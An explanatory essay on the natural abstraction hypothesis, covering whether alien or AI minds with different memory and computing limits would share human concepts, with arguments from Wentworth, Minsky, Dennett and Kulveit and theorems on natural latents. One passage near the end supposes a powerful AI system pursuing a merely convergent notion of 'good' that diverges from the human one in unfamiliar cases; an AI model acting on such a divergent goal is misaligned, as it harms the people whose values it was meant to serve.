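# Whether alien or artificial minds with different computational limits would form the same abstractions as humans

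## What an abstraction is and what it means for two minds to share one

An abstraction is a summary of a system that drops most of the detail and keeps what is useful for some range of predictions or actions. "Apple", "temperature" and "five" are all abstractions. A mind has to use abstractions because it is far smaller than the world it models. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, the structure of the world makes some summaries more useful than others, so a wide variety of minds, including human ones, will come to use the same ones. It is an open question whether this holds for minds with much more or less memory than a human brain, more computing time, or a different hardware design. The answer affects how well people could understand an extraterrestrial intelligence or an advanced AI system.

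### From electrons to logic gates

Engineers describe a computer chip at several levels of abstraction. At the lowest level the chip is a mass of moving electrons, far too many to follow. Erik, Leon and Lawrence (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, point out that one can ignore almost all of that detail, track only the voltages at various points, and still predict the chip's behaviour nearly as well. One can also drop the exact voltages and treat the chip as an idealised logic circuit. Wentworth's example in *What is Abstraction?* is a NAND gate, a component that outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. Readings of 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts both count as a logical 0. Noise in the wires occasionally spoils the reading, so the summary is slightly unreliable. But someone who types "4+3" and wants to know what will appear on the monitor can ignore the exact voltages, which have no relevance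 more than a few microns away (*Abstraction = Information at a Distance*).

Each of these steps is a function that takes a detailed state of the chip and returns a shorter description. It discards information whenever two different states give the same output. It also sorts the states into groups, one for each output. *A Group-Theoretic Approach to Computational Abstraction* (Yu, Mineyev and Varshney, 2018) defines an abstraction of a set as a partition of it, which is a division into groups that do not overlap and leave nothing out. The names of the groups don't matter, so someone who swapped the words "man" and "woman" would still be drawing the same distinction.

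Most functions of this sort are useless, so the definition must specify what a summary should keep. Wentworth says it should keep the information needed to answer some set of questions. A street map of New York omits potholes and power lines but can still be used to answer questions about routes. He notes that if we could pick the questions after seeing the summary, anything would count as an abstraction of anything, because there would always be some questions it could answer. He therefore looks for large sets of questions that all need roughly the same information. For a gas near equilibrium, the temperature, the number of particles and the volume of the container are enough to predict the other large-scale measurements, such as pressure. On his account, this is a fact about the gas and doesn't depend on who is asking.

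### The hypothesis in three parts

Wentworth, in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, splits the hypothesis into three claims:

1. Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system.
2. Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
3. Convergence: a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

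Some version of the first claim is hard to dispute. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* estimates that an atom-by-atom description of an apple has something like 10²⁵ degrees of freedom. For many purposes, a handful of variables such as position and momentum is enough. Wentworth also tested the claim on a simulated network of randomly connected variables. He found that the information linking two distant regions of 110 variables each had only about 3 to 10 dimensions, depending on how one counts. This result doesn't bear on human-compatibility, because people have no everyday concepts for the parts of a random network. Convergence is the contested claim, and much of the dispute is over whether minds agree because of how the world is or because the minds are similar.

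Whether AIs share human abstractions matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, because people mostly describe what they want in abstractions, such as families or music, not as arrangements of particles. A person can give an AI a goal in those terms only if the AI has the concepts or can translate them. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane et al., 2023) therefore puts agreement on concepts before agreement on values.

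### Computational limits and other causes of difference

A computational limit is a bound on a mind's memory, on its computing time, or on the operations that its hardware does cheaply.

The Rubik's cube shows how memory limits can affect which abstractions a mind needs. Griffiths (2020) explains in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that any scrambled cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions have little structure in common and are stored in a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers use methods that take around 50 moves but fit in a short booklet. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred move sequences and work through subgoals, such as completing one side. A person therefore needs the category "one side complete", while a mind with the full table could solve the cube without it.

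A commenter on *What is Abstraction?* raised an awkward case about computing time with Wentworth. Suppose a good summary is encrypted and the key is supplied only as the solution to an NP-hard problem, a type of problem for which no known method stays fast as the problem grows. The encrypted text still contains everything in the summary, so a mind with unlimited computing time could read it, but a mind with an ordinary amount would see only noise. Wentworth replied that he had generally assumed, in effect, infinite computing power. He expected that under a version of probability theory for limited reasoners, the encrypted text would no longer count as an abstraction.

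According to *Less is More* (2025), the brain's energy budget limits both its working memory and the rate at which its neurons operate, whereas large language models (AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text) get their speed from heavy parallel processing. Because of this difference in hardware, a category that depends on comparing thousands of stored cases at once could presumably be practical for a data centre but impractical for a person, even if both could manage it eventually.

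These limits trade off against one another. A lookup table saves time but uses more memory, and a machine without room for the table could search for each solution from scratch. A mind could therefore exceed humans on one limit and fall short on another, so minds can't all be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong.

Minds can also differ for reasons unrelated to computation. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay critical of the hypothesis, gives good examples of three such reasons.

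- Senses: two systems watch the same scene, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white camera. Only the first forms the concept "blue".
- Environment: an inhabitant of North Sentinel Island who has never come across a laptop has no concept of one.
- Goals: two systems play a game on a 6-by-6 board of black and white squares, whose colours they can flip. One scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The other scores for white squares around the rim and black squares in the central 4-by-4 block. They see the same board and face the same limit on program length, yet one would probably form the categories "top half" and "bottom half" and the other "rim" and "centre".

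The board game is a thought experiment, but it shows what a comparison would look like with everything held constant except one cause. Real cases rarely differ in only one way. The same essay argues that a tarantula lacks the information-processing hardware for the concept "Bulgaria". That is surely right, but a tarantula also has quite different senses and no interest in countries, so its ignorance of Bulgaria is poor evidence about computational limits in particular.

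### How two minds' categories can be related

Suppose the world has only eight states, one for each animal that might be in front of an observer: vampire bat, fruit bat, wolf, cow, eagle, parrot, penguin or ostrich. Each is a mammal or a bird, flies or doesn't, and gets its food mainly from animals or mainly from plants. No two match on all three counts. One mind, Alice, sorts them into mammals and birds. Another mind, Bob, might stand in any of four relations to her.

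Bob's categories may be identical to Alice's, whatever he calls them.

Bob's categories may be finer than Alice's, with each of his falling inside one of hers. If he separates flying from flightless animals within each of her groups, he has four groups: the two bats, wolf and cow, eagle and parrot, penguin and ostrich. He can always work out Alice's category from his own, but she can't work out his from hers. We would expect this if Bob were Alice with more memory.

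Alice and Bob may also share a stock of concepts but each use only part of it. Here the stock would be mammal-or-bird, flight and diet, and Bob might use flight alone. Wentworth takes a similar position in a reply under *Abstractions are not Natural*, where he expects highly capable, general-purpose minds to be able to use nearly all the natural abstractions in their environment, and weaker or narrower minds to use some subset. Erik and colleagues give the example of a rotating gear: one mind may track its speed and another its temperature, but none will track the thermal motion of one particular atom.

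The claim that two minds share a common stock of concepts is only interesting if the stock is small, because pooling any two minds' concepts produces a stock that covers both. There are 127 ways to split eight animals into two groups and 4,140 ways to sort them into any number of groups, so three concepts is a small stock by comparison. The stock also has to be roughly discrete, as Erik and colleagues explain. If minds could just as well track any weighted mixture of the gear's temperature and its speed, there would be endlessly many slightly different concepts and no reason for two minds to settle on the same one.

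The remaining relation is cross-cutting, where neither set of categories is finer than the other. Sorting animals by mammal or bird cross-cuts sorting them by flight, so this can happen even when two minds draw their categories from a common stock. But Bob might have a much stranger scheme, with vampire bat, cow, parrot and penguin in one group and fruit bat, wolf, eagle and ostrich in the other. Alice's two groups, mammals and birds, each contain two animals from each of his. If she learns to sort by flight as well, each of her four groups still contains one animal from each of his, so knowing an animal's group in her scheme still doesn't help her predict its group in his.

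Information theory can measure how much information these translations lose. Its basic quantity is entropy, the amount of uncertainty about something, measured in bits. Entropy is roughly the number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to find the answer. If the possible answers have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ. With eight equally likely animals, the question of which animal is present has an entropy of 3 bits, and the question of whether it is a mammal or a bird has an entropy of 1 bit. Dresp-Langley (2021) notes in *On Information Processing Limitations In Humans and Machines* that people take longer to respond when they must handle more information.

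Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about one thing after learning another. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing lowers the entropy of the other. For these eight animals, the mutual information between mammal-or-bird and flight is zero. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves theorems about when one mind can guarantee that its concepts will translate. It too treats a concept of Alice's as translating perfectly if it is a function of Bob's, and uses conditional entropy to measure the shortfall. The table applies conditional entropy to the animals, with Alice sorting by mammal or bird throughout.

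| Bob's groups | Bits Alice lacks to find Bob's group | Bits Bob lacks to find Alice's group | Bits Alice lacks after she learns to sort by flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals / birds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flying mammals / flightless mammals / flying birds / flightless birds | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fliers / non-fliers | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Vampire bat, cow, parrot, penguin / fruit bat, wolf, eagle, ostrich | 1 | 1 | 1 |

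Translation fails in both directions only where the categories cut across each other. If Bob sorts by flight, Alice can easily repair the failure by adding one concept from a short list. To translate Bob's strange grouping, she would have to tell all eight animals apart and then learn his rule, which is always possible in principle. Yu and colleagues note that any two partitions have a coarsest common refinement, the smallest set of groups from which both can be rebuilt. But this refinement can have many more groups than either partition, and a mind with little memory may be unable to store it.

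"Different minds form the same abstractions" could therefore mean several things. It could mean that all minds hold identical sets of concepts, which is false. Wentworth doesn't defend this claim, and he grants that a prehistoric tribe on an equatorial island would have no concept of snow. It could also mean that larger minds only split the categories of smaller ones, or that all minds draw on a small and roughly discrete stock of concepts. Erik and colleagues list a further claim, that any general-purpose mind can learn any concept in the stock once it becomes relevant, with the caveat that larger minds may track more detail than a human can cope with. Even then, people can share an abstraction in a weaker sense, by referring to it and reasoning about it. They can do this with the full range of DNA sequences found in a species of tree, which is Wentworth's example of a summary too big for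 a human brain to hold.

These distinctions affect how to interpret evidence. If a large AI system divided snow into forty types, that would count against the claim that minds form identical concepts, but not against the claim that they share a common stock of them. A concept that cut across every human category, and that people could not learn even after long exposure, would be much stronger evidence against shared abstractions.

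Behaviour alone often does not show which relation holds. A reader asked Wentworth whether it would be enough for different systems to give the same predictions and recommendations. Wentworth said it would not, because the hypothesis is about the structures that systems use internally. In the board game, a program that lists what to do for each of the 36 squares and a program that only checks "top half or bottom half?" can both play perfectly, but only the shorter program uses the abstraction.

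To compare concepts, researchers need to look inside the minds that hold them, and the artificial minds they study this way are most often neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. Training runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights slightly in whatever direction reduces its errors. Because nobody writes the network's categories in by hand, researchers have to find them in its representation, the pattern of internal activity by which a network or a brain encodes an input. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes in an identifiable part or direction of that activity. For example, a network that had learned the eight animals might have a single unit that responds to the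 ones that fly.

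## Arguments about aliens and unlimited minds

With no aliens to study, the oldest arguments on this question start from what any intelligent creature would have to be like. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1985) argued that people and aliens will be able to converse, provided the aliens are willing, because both will think in similar ways. He thought computational limits make minds alike, since every problem-solver has limited space, time and material, and few ways of thinking use them well. He admitted that his arguments were "very weak". If they hold at all, they give more reason to expect shared abstractions from minds that have to economise than from minds that don't.

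### Minsky's two arguments

Minsky's economics argument is about the ideas of a thing, a cause and a goal. Suppose a scene has 50 features. These have about a quadrillion subsets, so a creature that stored each scene whole would practically never see the same one twice, and its memories would be useless. If it divides scenes into objects, it meets the same objects repeatedly in new arrangements and can learn how they behave. Dividing scenes into objects also requires less brain tissue, because the creature can apply all of its mental machinery to one part of a problem and then reuse it on the next. Goals help it manage its time in a similar way.

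An imaginary critic in Minsky's essay asks why aliens couldn't take in whole scenes at once, without cutting them up. Minsky replies that this would take a lot of resources, and he illustrates the problem with holograms, which some people had proposed as a model of memory. Holograms make it easy to check whether one picture contains a copy of another, but hard to check whether two parts of a picture are related in a particular way. Two holograms also won't match at all unless their scenes are nearly identical. This is a good objection to holograms, but it doesn't rule out designs nobody has thought of. Minsky similarly concedes that he can't prove every intelligence must replace hard problems with easier ones, though he knows of no comparably powerful alternative.

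Minsky's other argument, which he calls the sparseness principle, is that when two simple processes produce similar results, the results tend to be exactly the same. His evidence came from an experiment on Turing machines, which are minimal models of a computer, each consisting of a finite list of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape. He set out to list all possible machines, starting with the smallest, and see what each one did. In one common format, there are 64 machines with one internal state, 20,736 with two and almost 17 million with three.

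Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow examined the first few thousand machines. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most fell into a loop. The few that did something more interesting all counted, endlessly making a string of symbols one symbol longer. Minsky concluded that any machine that counts in a similar but different way must be far more complicated. If so, a mind that tries simple ideas first would come across ordinary counting many times before it found an alternative.

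His explanation is that each short rule set has an enormous number of consequences, and there are far too few short rule sets to produce every slight variation in those consequences. So we can't change one fact of arithmetic and leave the rest alone. If 139 and 145 were the same number, 6 would equal 0 and 4 plus 5 would equal 3, and nobody could use the system to keep track of sheep. If we delete the number 4 and fix the resulting inconsistencies, we end up with the old numbers under new names.

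As a schoolboy, Minsky spent days trying to invent numbers with three signs instead of two. Every attempt failed, and he later concluded that no such system exists. Strictly speaking, he was wrong, because the rules are consistent if one unit of each sign add up to zero and multiplication moves around the cycle of signs. But this apparently new arithmetic is just the complex numbers in an odd notation, so his mistake rather supports his principle.

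### How far sparseness reaches

Minsky works out the argument only for arithmetic. He suspects that ideas about objects, causes and goals are isolated in the same way, but he gives no comparable experiment for them.

Most everyday categories are not isolated. Arithmetic stops working if we remove a number, but "bird" is still a usable category without penguins, and so is "chair" with or without bar stools. Each has many usable categories close to it, some of them about as simple as the original. Sparseness is therefore no reason to expect two minds to draw the boundary in the same place. It might still apply to the general idea of an object, meaning a part of the scene that stays together as it moves. Minsky accepts that sparseness must fail at some point, because complicated things allow many variations, but he doesn't know where that point is.

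Which ideas count as simple may also depend on a mind's hardware. Minsky and Bobrow ranked processes by the number of Turing machine rules they need, but neither brains nor computer chips run on Turing machine rules. For a device that could rotate an image in one step but needed a thousand steps to add one to a number, some geometrical ideas would be simpler than arithmetical ones. Minsky recognizes part of this problem when he observes that standing on two feet feels easy to people because complex machinery in the brain handles it without their noticing. He thinks some aliens might find it astonishing. Counting is probably simple enough to come early on almost any hardware, although only evidence from actual languages and animals can show how widely minds use it. The order in which a mind finds more complicated ideas could depend heavily on which operations its hardware can do in few steps.

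Minsky makes his largest concession when the critic asks about aliens who have evolved far beyond us: communication with them may be infeasible. He says his arguments may apply only to the earlier stages of mental evolution, when creatures still care about survival, communication and control of their surroundings. He hopes that even very advanced minds would keep some way of accounting for the space and time they use, which people could recognise. The concession follows from his argument, because if scarcity makes minds similar, then minds with far more resources have less reason to resemble ours.

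### Whether aliens would share our science

Carl Sagan and others argued more directly that aliens live in the same universe under the same physical laws, so their science should overlap with ours and give us something to talk about. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher (1987), in *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science*, calls this the "one-world one-science argument" and rejects it. He says that nature and the creatures who study it both shape science. Aliens might well develop a science of the same world, but its formulation, subject matter and concepts would probably differ from ours.

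Not all of these differences threaten the natural abstraction hypothesis. Human physicists can formulate mechanics in terms of forces or energy, and they translate between the two without much trouble. A species that lives in deep water under permanent cloud might have an excellent theory of currents and no astronomy. Its science would cover different subject matter, but it would still draw on the common stock of concepts, and it could presumably learn about stars if someone showed it one. Only a difference in concepts that resisted translation would count against the hypothesis, and Rescher's general point that inquirers contribute to their science doesn't show that such differences would occur. His point also isn't mainly about computation, since the deep-water species lacks astronomy because of where it lives, and more memory wouldn't help.

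In *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?* (2025), the physicist Daniel Whiteson and the cartoonist Andy Warner ask whether aliens with spaceships need to have any science. They point out that people built pyramids and forged good swords through practice and lucky accidents, with little idea of why their methods worked. They also note that people in many places independently discovered how to use fermentation to make things like beer, bread and cheese, long before anyone had a microscope, and that most of these cultures credited a god with it. The cultures converged on a technique but explained it differently. Since they all had human brains, explanations can diverge without any difference in computational limits.

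Minds can also take a very long time to find a good abstraction within easy reach. Aristotle held that things containing earth naturally fall down. Whiteson and Warner describe how Galileo tested this by asking what happens when someone drops a rock on a moving boat. The rock can't fall straight down both for a passenger and for a person on the shore, so "straight down" only makes sense relative to an observer. The experiment takes ten minutes with a rock and a rowboat, but it came more than a thousand years after Aristotle. Human brains were evidently capable of the idea all along. Even if a claim about what minds will "eventually" find is true, it may be little help in predicting which abstractions a particular mind has at a particular time.

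For Whiteson and Warner, the important question is whether aliens want explanations at all. They think we can't know this until we meet some.

### Martians who can calculate everything

Minsky's aliens have to use computation sparingly, but a mind with no computational limits would not. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested the example of Martians to whom humans are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. Daniel Dennett, also a philosopher, discussed the example in *True Believers*, in a passage quoted on Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* page. The Martians can predict everything people do from the physics of their particles. When they look at Wall Street, they see vast crowds of subatomic particles, not brokers, buildings or bids.

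Dennett asked whether having a belief is an objective fact about what is inside a person, like having a virus, or partly a matter of interpretation, like having style or talent. The Martians are a problem for the first view. They make perfect predictions without ever mentioning beliefs, so perhaps beliefs are just a convenience for creatures who can't do the physics.

Dennett argues that the Martians would be missing something real. A broker can place the same order by telephone, by keyboard or on a slip of paper. The particles move quite differently in each case, but the effect on the market is much the same. A Martian could calculate one of these cases exactly without noticing what they all have in common, which is an objective pattern in human behaviour. Dennett also argues that the Martians would have to think of themselves as having beliefs and goals, however they described humans.

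The Martians could simulate every way of placing an order, compare the outcomes and find the pattern. They could therefore form the concept "order", but they don't need it for prediction. So the example undermines the claim that every possible mind will use human abstractions, but not the claim that these abstractions correspond to something in the world.

*Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) argues against rejecting a concept like belief just because no rule can decide whether a sentence about beliefs is true in any arbitrary state of the world. Such concepts have meaning only within approximate theories. If a Martian showed us a random arrangement of particles and asked whether it believed anything, we would have no sensible answer, but we could still apply the concept to brokers.

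A real mind could be vastly more powerful than a human one and still fall far short of the Martians. In a box of gas, small errors about the positions of molecules grow with every collision. Predicting where each molecule will be some time later therefore takes almost perfect knowledge of the starting positions and enough computing power to follow every collision. Anyone with less has to settle for a statistical description, in which the total energy determines how the molecules' speeds are distributed. A person and a machine a billion times more capable would both be in this position, so both would need the concept of energy or something equivalent. Weather is different. Forecasters with bigger computers can use finer detail, and a mind that far exceeded ours might track weather patterns that we have never named.

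### The pixel game

The board game from *Abstractions are not Natural* also shows on a small scale how memory can affect a mind's categories. The player tries to make the top half of the board black and the bottom half white, but can move a cursor only one square at a time and flip only the square under it.

A table with one instruction for each of the 36 squares plays as well as a short program with one rule for each half. The essay proposes training two systems on the game, with a heavy penalty for long programs in only one of them. The unpenalised system could end up with the table and the penalised system with the two halves. Their abstractions would then differ only because their memory limits differ.

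The table's categories are finer than the short program's but don't cut across them, since anyone who has the table can recover the halves by listing which squares should be black. The table also abstracts, because it ignores the colours of the 35 squares that aren't under the cursor. A table with a separate entry for every cursor position on every possible board would need about 2.5 trillion entries. Changing the goal to rims and centres produces categories that cut across top and bottom. In this game, then, changing the memory limit makes the categories finer or coarser, and only a change of goal makes them cut across each other.

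The essay predicts that defenders of the hypothesis would dismiss the example because the two systems were under different pressures, and that they would make the same exception for differences in senses, surroundings and goals. After enough exceptions, the hypothesis would mean only that minds agree if they are identical in every respect, which the essay calls the "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis".

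In his reply under *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth agrees that minds must live in mostly the same environment to converge on the same abstractions, but he doesn't require similar constraints or goals. He says that one of the clearest ways to falsify the natural abstraction hypothesis would be to find that minds with different constraints or goals don't converge. He doesn't require similar senses either, although he expects minds with very different senses to need more capability before they converge. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves, for example, but both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew.

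He adds the condition that the pressures on a mind must favour fairly general-purpose abilities, and that the mind must acquire them. This excludes both programs in the pixel game, since neither can do anything but play it. One commenter shows how a broader task could change the outcome. If the two systems with different goals played on the same board, each would have to predict the other's moves, and the system whose goal involved top and bottom would benefit from learning about rims and centres.

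The condition is reasonable, but it could also make the hypothesis very hard to refute, because defenders could dismiss any mind with strange concepts as insufficiently general. Preventing this requires measuring a mind's capability by what it can do before looking at its concepts. *Abstractions are not Natural* criticizes a similar pattern in its author's conversations, where people readily agree that many systems have different abstractions but don't treat this as evidence against the hypothesis.

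Wentworth expects capable minds to agree on natural abstractions because he thinks efficient, correct reasoning relies on them. He argues that a mind without them needs exponentially more computation, as in a full quantum-level simulation, or exponentially more training data, and that a mind using the wrong abstractions will make bad predictions.

The strength of this argument depends on how much computation or memory an abstraction saves. Simulating every particle in an apple would take so much computation that no physically possible mind could ignore the saving. In the pixel game, doing without the abstraction takes 36 instructions instead of a handful, and even for a board of a million squares, the table of instructions would fit easily on a phone. A mind with plenty of memory has little reason to use an abstraction for such a small saving.

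A capable model might therefore not learn every natural abstraction. Some abstractions are necessary for certain tasks, but many are only useful. Training changes a network only where a change improves its score, so once the 36-case table plays perfectly, training won't move the network towards the two halves unless someone penalises length. Evolution or training may also fail to reach some useful abstractions because no series of small improvements leads to them. Wentworth's argument is strongest for abstractions that are both hard to do without and easy to find gradually. It is much weaker for a concept such as "promise", which a powerful mind might not need for most purposes.

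The honeybee's waggle dance, which tells other bees where food is, raises the same issue. Defenders of the hypothesis can say that people are able to learn the bees' categories. The essay's author responds that learning them took years of study by people who particularly wanted to understand bees. He thinks "naturally converge" is misleading if minds share abstractions only when one sets out to learn the other's.

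### Convergent abstractions

Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, took a more cautious position in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (May 2026), which compares abstractions to body shapes. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs look alike, although their ancestors looked very different, because they all had to swim fast without wasting energy. But the shape also depends on having a backbone, which evolved only once. Squid, which have no backbone, hunt in the same water and look nothing like sharks. Kulveit thinks that minds similarly converge on abstractions when they learn in similar environments under similar pressures, and that their abstractions may differ if the pressures or the minds' design change.

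Some of these pressures apply to every mind, because computation uses physical resources and compressing knowledge saves them. Kulveit therefore expects any aliens in our universe to discover arithmetic, geometry, approximate objects and causes. If they were about our size and lived at about our pace, he would also expect them to have concepts of liquids, containers, tools and markets. He would expect concepts of apples, chairs, money and promises only from aliens who studied Earth or learned from human data. Each successive group requires the minds to have more in common besides physics. Minsky's list of what aliens would share looks much like the first group, with some of the second.

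Agreement between two similar systems can support both hypotheses, because they may form the same concept due to the structure of the world or due to their similarity. Kulveit's main example is a type of image classifier that agrees with people on ordinary photographs but not on slightly altered ones, and that agrees with them much better after a change in design. *An Ontology of Representations* makes the related argument that current AI systems are converging on the human-scale world as it appears through human instruments and theories.

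Some commenters doubted that natural and convergent abstractions really differ. One, commenting on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, pointed out that wings evolved repeatedly because of the physics of flight, so convergence and physical law are not separate explanations. That seems right about wings, but it doesn't settle the disagreement about how much else a mind must share with us before the physics has this effect. Another commenter was willing to assume only that minds need to predict well and use time and space efficiently. If convergence required more than these nearly universal pressures, the commenter wrote, the hypothesis would lose the strength that made it interesting.

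Another dispute was whether any way of measuring similarity is privileged. Colours that lie close together when described by their amounts of red, green and blue may lie far apart when described by hue, saturation and lightness. If concepts are clusters of similar things, minds that measure similarity differently will form different clusters. A defender of natural abstractions answered that information theory avoids the problem. In the defender's example, dots are drawn at random from two overlapping groups, and the picture is then bent smoothly. The clusters disappear, but the two groups are still the shortest explanation of the pattern, and a mind could in principle recover them. The defender admitted that human vision can't recover them in this case. This is a problem for applying the argument to minds with computational limits, because the bending destroys no information but still puts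 the concept beyond an observer who lacks the right processing.

Kulveit's most important example is the concept "good". He says that some people take the behaviour of Claude Opus 3, Anthropic's language model, as a sign that training can find a general and possibly natural abstraction of goodness. If so, it would be safer to let AI systems make important decisions. But if the model's concept is only convergent, it could match the human one in nearly all familiar cases and still differ from it when a powerful system produces as much "goodness" as it can.

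One commenter argued that human moral instincts are adaptations to life as a clever primate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals, so intelligent insects with an ant-like social structure might not share our idea of good. Another objected that instincts and concepts are separate, since humans are neither completely selfish nor completely altruistic by instinct, yet have both concepts. This objection is fair, and it means the insects could perhaps understand human goodness perfectly well without caring about it.

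In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, the AI safety researcher known as davidad argues that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the best language models came to understand a natural abstraction of good. He thinks the most efficient way to become strategically capable involves learning nearly all human concepts and making them more coherent. His opponent denies that humans or AIs have found such an abstraction. He notes that the models give contradictory moral answers depending on how a question is worded, and he sees no sign that they can settle hard cases, such as what makes one constitution better than another. Davidad grants that the models don't apply the concept reliably, and compares them to a calculus student who understands differentiation but still makes mistakes in the exam. He also says his confidence returned largely through conversations with the models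 themselves. This is weak evidence, because the models learned from an enormous amount of human writing about right and wrong and could have picked up the human concept from it even if no alien would ever arrive at it.

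## Theorems on when two minds must share a concept

Two models can make exactly the same predictions even if their internal parts are quite different. Suppose someone keeps flipping a bent coin. Alice's model contains a hidden quantity, the coin's bias, which is its chance of landing heads. She starts by treating every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Bob's model has no such quantity. He imagines an urn with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails", and after each flip he adds a ball to match the result. The share of heads balls is his probability that the next flip will be heads. After 7 heads in 10 flips, 8 of his 12 balls are heads, so his probability is 2/3. Alice averages over all the biases that could have produced those flips and also gets 2/3. The two models assign the same probability to every possible sequence of flips, so no experiment with the coin can favour one over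 the other.

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous, notably in a 1975 article on "empirically equivalent systems of the world". It is serious for the natural abstraction hypothesis because two species could both predict the world perfectly and still share no concepts. Yet people mostly understand each other. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they hear it. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure, without inspecting Bob's mind, that her concept is a function of his.

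### A concept that must translate

Alice and Bob are now two Bayesian agents, which means that they hold beliefs as probabilities and revise them by the rules of probability. Each uses a latent variable, a quantity that a model doesn't observe but uses to explain what it does observe. Call Alice's latent *A* and Bob's *B*. Their observations come in two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂, usually from different places or times. Wentworth and Lorell make two assumptions:

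- Agreement on observables: both agents give every combination of observations the same probability, so P(*X*₁, *X*₂) is the same in both models.
- Mediation: each agent's latent explains all the dependence between the two parts. For Alice, P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *A*) = P(*X*₁ | *A*) · P(*X*₂ | *A*), and the same holds for Bob with *B*.

Alice's latent is a natural latent if it also satisfies redundancy, meaning that either part, *X*₁ or *X*₂, is enough to work it out. In symbols, *A* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. For example, a bike's colour is redundant across a photograph of the bike, since any small patch of the bike's frame shows the colour.

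The central theorem is that if *M* mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂, and *R* is redundant across them, then *R* is a function of *M*. Intuitively, everything *X*₁ and *X*₂ have in common has to pass through *M*, including *R*.

The exact version has a short proof. For any fixed value of *M*, the two parts are independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent too. Both equal *R*, so they always match. Independent quantities that vary would sometimes differ, so these two must be constant. Each value of *M* therefore allows only one value of *R*.

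If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and Bob's latent mediates by assumption, so hers is a function of his. In the earlier animal example, Bob's categories can match Alice's or subdivide them, but none of his can include animals from two of hers. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so they are the same concept under different labels.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent, which trivially satisfies mediation because once he knows *X*₁, he can learn nothing more from it about *X*₂. He could also use *X*₂. For Alice's concept to be a function of Bob's whichever latent he chooses, it must be a function of *X*₁ alone and also of *X*₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

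Real minds may share concepts that the theorem doesn't guarantee, because using *X*₁ as a latent means memorising half of the data, which a mind with limited memory often couldn't do. The converse applies only to latents that explain all the dependence. By the central theorem, a redundant variable that explains only some of it is still a function of any mediator.

### A gas and a coin

For a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the exact states of two separate chunks, down to the position and velocity of every molecule. Temperature is very nearly redundant, because you can estimate it from the average energy of the molecules' motion in either chunk. Even a cubic millimetre of air contains about 25 quadrillion molecules, enough to fix the temperature to within several parts in a billion. Temperature also mediates between the chunks. As long as they aren't too close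 together, chaotic collisions wipe out any other connection between them, so once you know the temperature, the details of one chunk don't help you predict the other.

Suppose aliens have never thought of temperature but have their own quantity that explains everything the chunks have in common. By the theorem, this quantity determines the temperature. It might be the average speed of the molecules, or it might be a much longer description from which the temperature can be calculated.

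Few real cases meet the theorem's conditions exactly, so it has a version that allows for errors. The mediation error is the number of bits that one part still reveals about the other once the mediator *M* is known. The redundancy error is the larger of the conditional entropies H(*R* | *X*₁) and H(*R* | *X*₂), which measure the uncertainty about *R* that remains after seeing just one part. The uncertainty about *R* given *M* is then at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

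Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin that Carol flips in two batches of 1,000. Like Alice, Carol starts by treating all biases as equally likely. The mediator is the bias, and its mediation error is zero because the flips are independent once the bias is known. The redundant variable is the median of a batch, which for coin flips is whichever side came up more often.

The two batches nearly always have the same winner unless the coin is close to fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within roughly 0.03, so the winner of the other batch is in real doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. This has about a 6% chance of happening, and when it does, the uncertainty about the winner is nearly one bit. The redundancy error should therefore be around 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058. The theorem implies that someone who knows the bias is uncertain about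 the winner by at most about 0.12 bits, compared with one bit for someone who knows nothing. A more careful count of the errors halves this bound to 0.058 bits.

Bob's urn also fits the theorem. The number of heads balls after the first batch mediates between the batches, because the order of the earlier flips doesn't help predict the later ones. Bob can tell the winner from his urn. He can also estimate Alice's bias to about two decimal places, even though he has no concept of bias. He can't recover the fourth decimal place, but two batches of this size hardly depend on it. The winner isn't a natural latent, because if one batch has 900 heads, the other will probably have about 900 too, and someone who knows only that heads won can't predict that.

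### What the guarantee leaves out

Agreement on observables is a strong assumption for minds with different computational limits. If a program generates digits from a short seed, a mind with enough computing time can predict digits that look like noise to a mind without it. But Alice and Bob need to agree only about the two parts in question and where to divide them. A person and a supercomputer may make quite different weather forecasts and still meet the assumption for a box of gas.

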